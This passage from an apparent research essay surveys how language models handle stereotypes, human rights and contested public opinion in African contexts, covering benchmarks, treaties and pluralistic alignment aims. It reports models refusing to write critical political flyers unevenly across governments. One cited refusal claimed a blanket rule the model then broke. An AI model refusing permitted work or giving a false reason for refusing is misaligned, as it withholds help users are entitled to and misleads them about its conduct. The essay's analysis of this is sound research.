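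The figures combine stereotypes of every kind, so they don't show whether models endorsed stereotypes about women more often in Hausa than in English.

### Stereotyping or misunderstanding

The rise from 15.8% to 30.2% could mean that Hausa brings out associations the model doesn't apply in English, or just that the model makes more mistakes in Hausa. Dev and colleagues had warned that plain error can produce a wrong inference, and AfroBench found models much weaker at this kind of task in African languages.

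The remedy is to include sentence pairs that match groups with random attributes. In this invented example, a model endorses 15% of stereotypes in English and 30% in Hausa:

| Case | Stereotypes | Random pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15% | 2% | 13 points |
| Hausa, if the model makes more mistakes | 30% | 17% | 13 points |
| Hausa, if the model stereotypes more | 30% | 2% | 28 points |

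Jha and colleagues compared stereotypes with random pairs. For groups from sub-Saharan Africa, ELMo, an early language model, made the wrong inference for 40.9% of stereotypes and 37.0% of random pairs, so most of its apparent stereotyping was ordinary error. Another model, ELECTRA, made the wrong inference for 19.1% of stereotypes but only 2.3% of random pairs, so most of its wrong inferences did depend on the stereotypes. SAFARI reports no such comparison, which leaves the rises in Akan and Hausa unexplained.

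Gemini 3 Pro had higher rates than Gemini 2.5 in all eight conditions, including English. This is evidence against ordinary error as the full explanation, since one would expect a stronger model to make fewer mistakes in simple logic. Perhaps stronger models have learned more of these associations, or perhaps they treat an odd pair of sentences as if it must have some connection. Testing random pairs would also help distinguish these explanations.

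### AfriStereo's forced choice

Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025), in *AfriStereo*, measured stereotyping in another way. They collected 1,163 stereotypes through an online survey of 107 volunteers, 68% of them in Nigeria and the rest in Kenya and Senegal. They paired each stereotype with its opposite, such as "Women are caring" and "Women are uncaring", and compared the probabilities that a model gave the two sentences:

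bias score = log P(stereotype) − log P(opposite)

The score is positive when the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability. A model with no preference should have a positive score for about half of the pairs. Nine of the eleven models favoured the stereotype significantly more often than that, in 63% to 78% of pairs. Llama 3.2 3B favoured it most often. FinBERT, which was trained on financial text, favoured it in exactly 50% of pairs.

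Unlike SAFARI's test, AfriStereo's has no neutral answer, so a model has to lean one way or the other. The test also needs direct access to a model's probabilities, which ruled out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The models tested were fairly small and dated from 2019 to 2024. AfriStereo supports the finding that models have absorbed associations familiar to Africans, but because Le Beux and colleagues tested only in English, it can't confirm that an African language makes those associations stronger.

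AfriStereo's results may also exaggerate stereotyping. "Caring" is a far more common word than "uncaring", so a model might prefer it whatever group the sentence was about. Many of the other opposites just add "not", as in "Maasai are not warriors", which people rarely write. AfriStereo takes its method from *StereoSet* (2020) but omits the unrelated third option that checks whether a model prefers sensible sentences. Comparing "Women are caring" with "People are caring" would show how much of the preference is specific to women.

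The stereotypes counted include flattering ones such as "Doctors are smart." Qwen 2.5 7B preferred the stereotype in every pair about professions, but this may partly reflect a preference for conventional sentences.

### Stereotypes and public opinion

Even an accurate measurement of a model's stereotyping wouldn't show whether the model had moved closer to African opinion. SAFARI's interviewers asked, "What stereotypes do you know in your society and community?" AfriStereo told its volunteers that they didn't have to believe the views they reported. Both datasets record what people have heard, and someone may report a saying about women because they resent it.

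Claude Opus 4.5's rate in SAFARI rises from 15.8% to 30.2% in Hausa, but SAFARI has no data showing whether this brings the model closer to Nigerian public opinion or takes it farther away. If we simplify by treating the rate as the model's chance of agreeing with a typical stereotype, the answer depends on how many Nigerians agree with that stereotype. If 10% did, the model would go from about 6 points away from the public to about 20. The gap would instead shrink from about 44 points to about 30 if 60% agreed.

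Its ratings of how commonly people use a stereotype don't fill the gap, because they are participants' impressions of other people, which can be badly wrong. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) used representative surveys from 60 countries to compare people's views on women's rights with their beliefs about others' views. A country chart from the Becker Friedman Institute (2023) includes all four of SAFARI's countries. According to the paper's abstract, people in less gender-equal countries underestimate support for women's freedom to work outside the home, particularly among men.

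*Misperception of peer beliefs reinforces inequitable gender norms among Tanzanian men* reports a similar error. The men overestimated their peers' support for gender inequity, and older and poorly educated men did so the most. People can thus believe that others in their society hold more traditional views than they do. A model that learned from what people say about one another might pick up the same misperception.

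A national average would be of little use for ethnic stereotypes. A saying about Kikuyu businessmen, for example, may be popular among other Kenyans but rejected by most Kikuyu. In *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, Davani, Pérez-Urbina and colleagues (2025) recommend recording who holds a stereotype as well as whom it is about. They also distinguish how often an association appears in a model or its data from how widespread it is in society. SAFARI records its participants' ethnicity and gender, but the participants told interviewers which stereotypes they knew, not which they held.

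### Data that would tell them apart

Researchers could ask a representative sample of Nigerians whether they agree with each of a few dozen SAFARI stereotypes. The survey would have to record each respondent's language, gender and ethnic group, and let people answer in private. Models would then answer the same questions in English and Hausa, and predict how many Nigerians agree with each stereotype.

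The list should include statements that most speakers of the language reject, as in the proposed Swahili test, and also random pairings of groups and attributes. If the model agreed more with everything when tested in Hausa, its higher score on SAFARI would not be evidence that it reflects Nigerian views.

Written output needs its own comparison, because the models in the gender-role study answered questions one way and cast their characters another. A model might reject a stereotype about women whenever it is asked, and still write it into most of its scripts. To test this, researchers could have the same models write Hausa scripts about the groups in the survey, and ask Hausa readers who don't know the study's purpose to describe the characters.

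## When a less Western model conflicts with human rights

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that, of all the publics in the World Values Survey, Kenyans agreed most often that a man should always know where his girlfriend or wife is. A model that reproduced Kenyan opinion would reproduce this view, which is hard to reconcile with the equality of women that human rights documents protect. Zhou and colleagues conclude that less Western models were already 2% to 4% more likely to produce outputs that violate human rights, but their figures support this only weakly.

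### How the study scored five models

The researchers put questions from the seventh wave of the WVS to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, the Chinese model Qwen, and BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages. They compared each model's distribution of answers with each country's, then ranked the countries by their similarity to the model.

Like Qi and colleagues, they also measured each part of WEIRD separately, using political rights for "Democratic", and ranked the countries on each. To compare two rankings, they used the Kendall rank correlation. It takes every possible pair of countries and checks whether both rankings put the same country first. Leaving ties aside, the formula is:

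τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

GPT-3.5 scored 0.42 for democracy, which means the rankings agreed on about 71% of pairs. BLOOM, the least WEIRD model, scored 0.30, or about 65%, so even its answers were closer to those of democracies than those of other countries.

Language models also judged the answers. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM each read a question, its answer and a human rights document, and decided whether the answer violated any of the document's articles. The researchers counted a violation if at least two of the three models found one. They did this with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and with Southeast Asian, Arab and African human rights documents.

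The table gives the average of each model's five WEIRD correlations, then the percentage of its answers that the judges counted as violations.

| Model | WEIRD average | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.24 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
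| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

The "2% to 4%" is the gap in percentage points between GPT-4 and the two less WEIRD models under the Universal Declaration. GPT-3.5 is as WEIRD as GPT-4, but its rate was only 0.1 points below Qwen's. Under the African Charter, BLOOM had a slightly lower rate than GPT-3.5, and under the Southeast Asian declaration GPT-3.5 had the highest rate. GPT-4 did best under every document, but it was probably also the most capable of the five, so its lead may have little to do with culture.

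The gaps are also small. The percentages for separate groups of rights differ in steps of about 0.3 percentage points, which suggests roughly 350 answers per model. If so, BLOOM had only about 13 more violations than GPT-4.

Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand against the Universal Declaration, with an expert settling their disagreements, and found that the model judges were right 91% of the time. If about 14% of those answers were violations, a judge that never found any would have been right 86% of the time, only five percentage points less. Nobody checked the judges' verdicts under the African Charter.

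### What counted as a violation

Many of the examples concern gender. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. GPT-3.5 and Qwen agreed that men should provide for the family, and GPT-3.5 also agreed that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility. Zimbabweans were the public most likely to agree with each of these three statements. But GPT-3.5 and BLOOM, the most and the least WEIRD models, both agreed that a man should always know where his partner is, the view that best illustrates the study's concern.

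Some of the verdicts are odd. When asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in "this country's elections", GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often". The judges counted this answer as a violation of political rights, although it describes an abuse without approving of it.

"Violation" is also a strong word for an opinion. Human rights treaties mainly bind states, and a person who says their own religion is the only acceptable one is exercising their freedom of expression. The percentages are better understood as a rough measure of how often answers conflict with the principles behind the articles.

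### Newer models

All five models are now old. Researchers have since run related tests on newer ones, though they didn't measure how WEIRD the models were.

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in eight languages, including Zulu, with 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right. GPT-4.1 rated each written answer from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Every model accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. Average ratings in Zulu ranged from 1.74 for Claude to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5 72B, but these figures are uncertain because the Zulu was machine-translated.

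Most of the models changed their answers easily. In English, their average ratings were 3.10 points higher when they were told to champion government authority than when they were told to champion individual rights, on a scale that spans only four points. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant, averaging 2.4 even when told to defend authority. A model that respects rights by default may therefore stop doing so when a prompt assigns it a different persona.

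*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) put 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to ChatGPT 5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Fanar 2, a model from Qatar's national AI programme. People judged the answers. The figures are percentages of answers.

| Model | Upheld the right | Partly | Contradicted it | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.1 | 15.5 | 11.2 | 0.1 |
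| Gemini | 48.8 | 15.5 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Grok | 45.4 | 12.5 | 42.1 | 0.0 |
| Fanar | 50.3 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 12.5 |

The Qatari model contradicted the Declaration about as rarely as ChatGPT, while two American models did so more than three times as often. Country of origin is a poor measure of a model's values, but these results don't suggest that Western models are reliably better on rights. The rates would be lower in everyday use, because Raad and colleagues wrote the questions to put the models under pressure. They also judged strictly, so a model could be counted as contradicting the Declaration for favouring heavier police patrols where crime statistics are worse.

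Raad and colleagues then had models judge the same answers. Of 711 answers that people had rated partly in line with the Declaration, GPT-4o-mini labeled 62% as contradicting it and Fanar only 9%. The choice of judge could therefore produce differences larger than the 2 to 4 points Zhou and colleagues found.

Neither of these newer studies used the African Charter, which Samway and colleagues leave to future work.

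### What the African Charter adds

The Organization of African Unity's *African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights* (1981) came into force in 1986, and nearly every African state has ratified it. Unlike the Universal Declaration, it is a treaty and binds those states. The two documents overlap a good deal but differ on several subjects that matter here.

| Subject | Universal Declaration | African Charter |
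|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equal rights without distinction of any kind; equality before the law | Much the same, plus a duty on states to end all discrimination against women |
| Family | The natural and fundamental unit of society; equal rights and free consent in marriage | The natural unit and basis of society, and custodian of morals and traditional values; nothing on consent to marriage |
| Duties | A general duty to the community | Three articles, with duties to respect one's parents, pay taxes and strengthen national solidarity, among others |
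| Peoples | No separate list | Equality, self-determination, natural resources, development, peace and a satisfactory environment |
| Property | No arbitrary deprivation | States may take property for public need or the general interest, under the law |
| Privacy | Protected | Not mentioned |

The rights of peoples in the African Charter reflect the struggle against colonial rule, and one article gives colonised peoples the right to free themselves. Under its preamble, civil and political rights also cannot be separated from economic, social and cultural ones. The models that Samway and colleagues tested therefore departed from the Charter when they protected civil and political rights better than the others.

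A model's answer could be consistent with one human rights document but not another. Raad and colleagues asked models whether a government should seize an indigenous burial ground to build a hospital for 50,000 people. Grok's answer favoured the seizure, which the researchers treated as a violation of the right to property. The African Charter allows exceptions to that right in the general interest, which makes the answer easier to defend, though the community could appeal to its rights as a people.

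Article 17 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights requires states to protect "morals and traditional values recognized by the community." Someone who wanted a model to follow custom could cite that clause, but the Charter doesn't put custom above equality. Article 18 describes the family as the guardian of tradition and, in the next paragraph, requires states to end discrimination against women. Individuals must preserve "positive" African cultural values in a spirit of tolerance. The Charter's supervisory commission may consider African practices when interpreting it, if they are consistent with international human rights norms.

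### Why rights might limit majority opinion

Suppose a father in Mali asks a chat model whether he should marry off his 15-year-old daughter. A model that followed public opinion would base its answer on what most Malian adults think. But opinion surveys such as Afrobarometer interview only adults, so they leave out the views of girls her age, even though the decision affects her most.

The case for limiting how closely a model follows public opinion is that a percentage shows how many people hold a view, but not whether they have the right to decide for the person who bears the consequences. Sometimes that person belongs to an outvoted minority or was never surveyed. A model should therefore refuse to recommend some kinds of treatment, however popular they are, and human rights documents are the most widely accepted list of them.

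Such a limit wouldn't affect much of the difference between African and Western publics, such as how important religion is in people's lives or whether they like China. A model could also still accurately forecast how many Malians approve of early marriage, because reporting a view is different from advising someone to act on it.

Two papers support roughly this kind of limit. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) argues that a model can fit local ways of speaking without endorsing every dominant norm, and that protections for vulnerable groups should limit how far it adapts. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that building a single doctrine into global systems would spread one culture's dominance, but rejects the conclusion that any value is acceptable. It would have models preserve the conditions that any moral community needs to deliberate and change.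 This limit is narrower than a full list of rights and might not cover the girl in Mali.

### Whether the list is Western

Critics can reply that human rights are a Western list, so a model that enforces them imposes Western values. This objection has some historical support, since only four African countries belonged to the UN in 1948, and one of them, South Africa, abstained from the vote on the Universal Declaration. The link that Zhou and colleagues report between Western answers and respect for rights may also come partly from their method, because they had GPT-4, one of the models closest to WEIRD countries, help decide which answers violated rights.

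But the people who ask for these rights are often African. In *APDF and IHRDA v. Republic of Mali* (2018), a Malian women's association and a Gambia-based organisation challenged Mali's family law before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. Parliament had passed a more equal law in 2009, but mass protests by Islamic organisations stopped it from taking effect. The 2011 version let girls marry at 16, or at 15 with special permission, while the normal age for men was 18. It also made religious and customary rules the default for inheritance, which could give a woman half as much as a man.

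Mali's government told the African Court that it had faced a threat of serious unrest, and that legal rules must not eclipse "social, cultural and religious realities". The judges, all of them African, ruled against Mali on marriage age, consent to marriage and inheritance. They relied mainly on treaties that Mali had ratified, including the Maputo Protocol, an African treaty on women's rights that sets the minimum age of marriage at 18. The ruling was the court's first under that treaty, according to CGLJ Resource Hub's *African Court Finds Mali’s Family Law Violates Human Rights Obligations* (2018).

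The case comes close to directly testing whether popular pressure can override rights, but it doesn't show what most Malians wanted. The women's association and its partner told the court that much of the population had welcomed the 2009 law. The large protests showed that many people felt strongly, but a survey might still have found that most Malians disagreed with the protesters.

### Whether African documents settle the matter

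A company could base its limits on documents that African states have written and ratified themselves, and so avoid the charge of imposing foreign values. This works well for the father in Mali, because the Maputo Protocol is clear on his case and 46 of Africa's 54 countries have ratified it (Cullinan, 2026, *Anti-rights Charter Faces ‘Very Long Process’ To Reach African Union*).

Ratification shows only what governments accepted, because publics rarely vote on treaties. Governments can also change their positions. allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026) reports that in June 2026, delegates from 20 countries endorsed a draft African Charter on Family, Sovereignty and Values at a conference in Accra. Supporters want to protect African norms and religious beliefs from what they call foreign ideologies. South Africa's delegation declined to endorse it because parts of the draft conflict with the country's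 Bill of Rights, and Mozambique wanted consultations at home first.

allAfrica (2026) reports that by late September a promoter of the draft was claiming that 40 countries had endorsed it. But Cullinan reports that the Accra meeting had no legal status and that, as of early September, the African Union had not received the draft. She adds that the conferences behind the draft have had support from an American group, Family Watch International, and from the Russian government, so opponents can allege foreign influence too.

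Some Africans agree with part of the draft. In Africa Is Country's *Between feminism and pan-Africanism* (2026), Hilmelda Tenkeu writes that she agreed with it for pages, but when she reached the passages about her own body, she felt forced to choose between pan-Africanism and feminism. If the African Union adopts the draft, a company that wants to follow "the African view" of rights will face the same choice.

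### One article, two readings

Even an agreed text leaves room for dispute about sexuality. Article 2 of the African Charter prohibits distinctions based on race, sex, religion and several other grounds, ending with "other status", but it doesn't mention sexual orientation.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which supervises the Charter, has interpreted it both for and against protecting sexual minorities. Its *Resolution on Protection against Violence and other Human Rights Violations* (2014) cites Articles 2 and 3 on behalf of people who suffer violence because of their real or supposed sexual orientation. In 2022, the commission refused observer status to three organisations, saying that the Charter doesn't expressly recognise sexual orientation as a right and that protecting sexual minorities was "contrary to the virtues of African values". Frans Viljoen, writing in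 The Conversation, calls this a departure from the commission's own practice. The two decisions can just about be reconciled, since one concerns violence and the other concerns which organisations may take part in meetings, but their reasoning conflicts.

Political pressure probably explains some of the change. After the commission granted observer status to the Coalition of African Lesbians in 2015, a council of African Union ministers asked it to withdraw that status in line with African values (Daily Maverick, 2018).

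National courts don't always follow public opinion or the commission. In February 2023, a few months after the commission's refusal, Kenya's Supreme Court ruled that the state may not stop people from forming an association purely because of their sexual orientation. Lawrence Mute describes the ruling as coming amid extreme social prejudice, which is consistent with Pew's survey, where a large majority of Kenyans disapproved of homosexuality.

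This disagreement limits how far a list of rights can guide a model. On child marriage, the treaty states an age, so a model can apply it without choosing between interpretations. On sexuality, a company that counts only what the African texts expressly state would leave gay Africans dependent on whichever reading prevails at the time. If the company adopts the broader reading, it takes a side in a dispute among African institutions, though Kenya's highest court has at least partly agreed with that reading.

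## What a model could aim for where publics disagree

Human rights rule out some answers, but they leave a model several possible answers to most questions that divide publics. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three aims for a model that has to serve people with different values. It could present all the reasonable answers, answer from a perspective that someone has chosen, or give each answer as often as a particular population does. A company could also have its model decline to take a side.

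Suppose someone in Nairobi asks a chat model whether homosexuality is wrong, and someone in Accra asks whether China is a good partner for Ghana. In Pew's surveys, 80% of Kenyans called homosexuality morally unacceptable and 64% of Ghanaians had a favourable opinion of China. In both countries, a sizeable minority doesn't share the majority view.

### The three aims

Sorensen and colleagues call presenting all the reasonable answers Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton model's response to a question x covers the whole window:

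W(x) = the set of all reasonable answers to x

An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A company may add its own restrictions, for example for safety.

A steerable model receives a question x and a perspective a, and its answer M(x, a) has to be consistent with that perspective. The perspective can be a culture, a school of thought or a single value.

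A distributional model matches a population G:

probability that the model gives answer y = share of G that gives answer y

The replies below are invented. For the distributional model, they treat a favourable opinion of China as a "yes".

| Aim | Is homosexuality wrong? (Nairobi) | Is China a good partner for Ghana? (Accra) |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Many Kenyans say yes, often citing scripture or tradition. Others say that adults' private lives are their own business. The arguments on each side are… | Supporters point to trade and construction, critics to debt and illegal gold mining. The evidence on each is… |
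| Steerable | Asked for a Catholic bishop's view: the Church teaches that homosexual acts are sinful, but that gay people deserve respect. | Asked for an importer's view: yes, because Chinese suppliers keep prices low. |
| Distributional | "Yes" to about 80 users in 100, another answer to the rest | "Yes" to about 64 users in 100, another answer to the rest |
| Declining | "I don't take a position on this." | "I don't take a position on this." |

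### What goes wrong with each

An Overton model needs someone to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping the answers, and keeping those with a minimum level of support. With a minimum of 10%, Pew's figures on homosexuality would produce these windows:

| Country | Morally unacceptable | Any other response | What the model would present |
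|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5% | 95% | Only that it is not unacceptable |
| South Africa | 49% | 51% | Both views |
| Kenya | 80% | 20% | Both views |
| Nigeria | 96% | 4% | Only that it is unacceptable |

A method meant to show people a range of views would show Swedes one view and Nigerians the opposite one. Using the whole world as the reference population would show both views in both countries, but then Nigerians would read at length about an opinion that hardly anyone around them admits to holding. That may be a good thing, but the company would have to decide, because survey results can't settle the question.

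The definition also works badly for questions of fact. In Pew's survey, 67% of Ghanaians said that the Chinese government respects its people's personal freedoms. That is a significant part of the population, so the answer belongs in the window whatever the evidence. Sorensen and colleagues recognize the risk of false balance and propose that a model state how much support or certainty each answer has. This would improve the answer for the user in Accra, provided the model distinguished between how many Ghanaians hold this view and the evidence on censorship in China.

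A steerable model works well when the user names a perspective, because someone who asks for a bishop's view knows whose view they are getting. But most people just ask the question, so the model has to guess a perspective or use one the company picked in advance. Broad labels are also a problem, because "Answer as a Kenyan" covers both the 80% and the 20%. Sorensen and colleagues warn that such labels encourage stereotypes. Even so, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes fitting models to particular cultures as a popular use of steering.

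The distributional aim is the oddest of the three for users, because each answer they get is a single draw from the distribution. If a share s of the public says yes, a user who asks twice has a 2 × s × (1 − s) chance of getting two different answers. This is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for the question in Nairobi and 2 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.46 for the one in Accra. Few people would accept an adviser who changed sides nearly half the time. A gay man in Nairobi would also hear four times out of five that he is doing wrong, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that a model trained this way repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

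They recommend the distributional aim mainly for simulating populations and trying out surveys, where it makes sense. A model can also report that 80% of Kenyans disapprove without expressing that view as its own.

### Declining to take a side

Declining to answer looks safest for a company because the model can't impose a view it never states, but the user learns nothing. Refusals can also be uneven across governments, so a model that seems neutral in each conversation may favour some governments over others.

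The Oversight Board looked for this kind of unevenness in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, and one of the ten models it tested was Meta's. In March 2026 it asked the models about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers sent every request in English from an Australian internet address, so the answers didn't have to comply with the laws that might apply to a user in Thailand, for example.

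Two of the seven requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support the government. The other two were for a justification of violence or for satire depicting it.

| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion | 41% | 41% |
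| Material involving violence | 94% | 92% |

The models were even-handed about withholding their own opinions but uneven about helping users express theirs. This undermines the defense of refusal as neutral, because a person who wants a flyer has already taken a side and the model's own position is irrelevant.

Some refusals cited rules that the models didn't follow elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once saying that it couldn't make one about "any other political leader" either. It then wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Oversight Board rightly cautions that a model's explanation for refusing is poor evidence of the real cause.

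When the models did give opinions, their answers were more likely to recommend supporting governments in permissive places, and less likely to include good reasons to protest against governments in restrictive ones. Answers of the second kind usually cited the danger to protesters, which suggests caution rather than sympathy for autocrats. That caution may be sound advice for someone who lives under such a government, but it was irrelevant to the Australian user in the test.

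The study doesn't show that speech laws cause the refusals. It covers only ten places, and the two groups differ in other ways, including how much English text people write about their politics. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate for critical material despite its free press, so sensitivity about China may matter as much as a country's own laws. The sample also includes no African country and only places that the monitoring group Freedom House rates "free" or "not free", so it provides little evidence about countries in between.

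African specialists who responded to the study in ITWeb Africa's *Bias in AI chatbots triggers African concern* expected the problem to have a different cause in Africa. Faith Mpara, a technology policy specialist, said there is far less online text about Cameroon's Anglophone crisis or Nigeria's #EndSARS protests than about comparable Western events. Mpara also thinks that safety rules built on Western ideas of harm make models more likely to misclassify ordinary African political debate as incitement. Both claims are plausible, and repeating the board's flyer test with African governments would be an easy way to check the second.

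### What companies ask of their models

Companies have published some guidance on how their models should handle contested questions. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* treats political neutrality as a default. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists its headings, which include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Users can override both. This is close to an Overton model that becomes steerable on request. Another heading, "No topic is off limits", weighs against refusing to answer.

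Anthropic has trained Claude to discuss politics "as objectively and fairly as possible". Claude should avoid strong partisan stances on issues that it believes are complex and where it believes "reasonable people can disagree". This leaves the model to judge which issues qualify. If its sense of what is reasonable comes from mostly Western text and raters, it might treat taxation as open to debate but acceptance of homosexuality as settled, a view that many Swedes but few Kenyans share.

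Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants its model to mirror a public. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should "have good values", and compares it to a person with good personal values who is also extremely good at their job. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls human safety and human rights paramount to the company's mission, which limits what any majority could ask for.

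xAI has chosen differently. According to the Oversight Board, it aims to "maximize" user control, and its Grok 4 Fast almost never refused to give a political opinion. Asked whether Turkey's president had done a good job, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to give a yes or no, while Grok answered "No". A user in Accra who put the question about China to both might therefore get a summary of the debate from one and a verdict from the other.

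OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Such a framework sets out how a company intends its models to behave, and the board's results are a reminder that models don't always do so.

### Whose opinion counts

A model that adapts to "local" opinion needs a specific population to adapt to. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population that should be for a general product like ChatGPT, but do not answer the question.

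The continent is the weakest target for a model, since an African average can hide differences as large as the one between Mali and Botswana over Russia. Countries are better targets, and more practical because surveys sample them. But a model that matched South Africa as a whole would still misjudge many of the people who use it, since younger and older South Africans differ over China.

Members of an ethnic or religious group often have more in common than citizens of a nation do, and these groups cross national borders. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, give the example of the Hausa, whom colonial powers divided between English-speaking Nigeria and French-speaking Niger. A model that follows national opinion treats the Hausa as two publics, but it could instead follow the opinion of the Hausa as a whole. Groups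 have dissenters too, and a user may well be asking because they disagree with their own group.

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, tested how much estimates of a community's values depend on which people are included. They recruited over 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, screening them for long experience of the culture. The estimates changed when they used only some demographic groups or substituted people from another culture. Models playing members of the community reflected some groups much more than others. The dataset includes no African communities, and differences of language and religion are often larger within African countries than within Japan or South Korea.

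The other main finding is a bigger problem for every survey-based target. Participants' answers to abstract value questionnaires only weakly predicted which values they prioritized in concrete situations, and their priorities could reverse from one topic to another. A Kenyan may tell an interviewer that homosexuality is unacceptable and still urge a friend not to throw a gay son out of the house, and a model could reproduce the national percentages perfectly without predicting that advice.

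The right population for a model to reflect depends on what the user wants. If they ask what Ghanaians think of China, the obvious population is Ghana's, and the best answer gives the actual percentage who hold each view. If they ask how to behave at a Yorùbá funeral, the relevant people are those who will be there. For advice about the user's own life, the user's own values, which no survey can supply, matter most, within the limits that protect other people.

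### Guessing from language or location

A model usually has no record of the user's values, but it often has their language and sometimes their country, so it is tempting to guess the values from those.

The language a user writes in is a poor guide to which public they belong to. Smart and colleagues argue that technologists wrongly treat a language as defining a community. In former colonies, English or French may be the language of schools, courts and government without being what most people speak at home. A question in English from Nairobi is therefore some evidence that the user has been to school, but very little evidence that they share English or American views. Hausa is spoken in several countries, so a question in Hausa doesn't show which country the user is from.

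Location is a better guide to a user's views, but a model that treated every Kenyan as disapproving of homosexuality would still be wrong for a fifth of them, and one that treated every Kenyan as disapproving of divorce would be wrong for most. Some errors also do more harm than others. A gay Kenyan who gets the majority's answer may stop asking, while people in the majority lose little from a balanced one.

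OpenAI's February guidelines let models depart from some instructions, also called guidelines, because of cues such as context or the user's history. Models may depart from user-level defaults only when the user explicitly asks. Mowshowitz's list puts the objective point of view at user level. So a model that follows the document can change its tone or choice of examples for a question in Swahili, but the language alone isn't enough reason for it to argue from traditional Kenyan morality.

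A user's location is a good reason to mention Kenyan law, Ghanaian prices or a nearby clinic, and to include arguments that people in the country would expect to see, such as religious ones. The model can do both without assuming that the user agrees with those arguments, and that seems the right place to draw the line.

### Attempts to build such models

Researchers have tried to train models toward each aim, so far with little African data. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with models of particular communities and needed another model to merge their outputs.

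In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) worked on fitting models to individual countries' values. They drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the WVS and its European counterpart, then used language models to turn each person's survey answers into everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma has one reply that fits the respondent's values and one that doesn't. The released dataset has about 500,000 dilemmas, all in English.

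Zimbabwe is the only African country among the 20. The researchers chose most of the countries by sampling evenly from the regions of the Inglehart-Welzel map, and Zimbabwe, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan came from the "African-Islamic" region. They also left out questions that aren't about how people ought to behave, such as those on belief in God or religious attendance. This is sensible for a dataset about advice, but African and Western publics differ most clearly on religion.

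Agarwal and colleagues then trained five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one each for Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, to prefer the fitting replies. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas from a different framework, GLOBE, which scores societies from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions such as assertiveness and planning for the future. The measure was the average distance between the model's scores and the country's:

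mean error = ( |m₁ − c₁| + |m₂ − c₂| + … + |m₉ − c₉| ) / 9

Training reduced this error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India), with Zimbabwe in between. Telling the untrained model the user's country reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, which could be chance. In a blind comparison, people in India, Brazil and Japan picked the trained model's replies as more typical of their country about two times in three. The researchers couldn't find enough participants in Zimbabwe to run the comparison there. The GLOBE scores come from middle managers, so the evaluation for Zimbabwe measures only how well the model matches managers there.

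The five trained models also stayed far more alike than the five countries are. They preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles, so much of the improvement may come from a change that all five share, away from the model's default and toward something generally less Western. Training the model to imitate the fitting replies, without comparing them with the others, preserved 30%.

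Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found the same loss in six small open models. They trained the models on WVS answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Morocco and Tunisia, then had them answer as particular respondents, described by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. For questions with ordered answers, they measured the similarity of two responses by the number of steps between them, as Liu and colleagues did.

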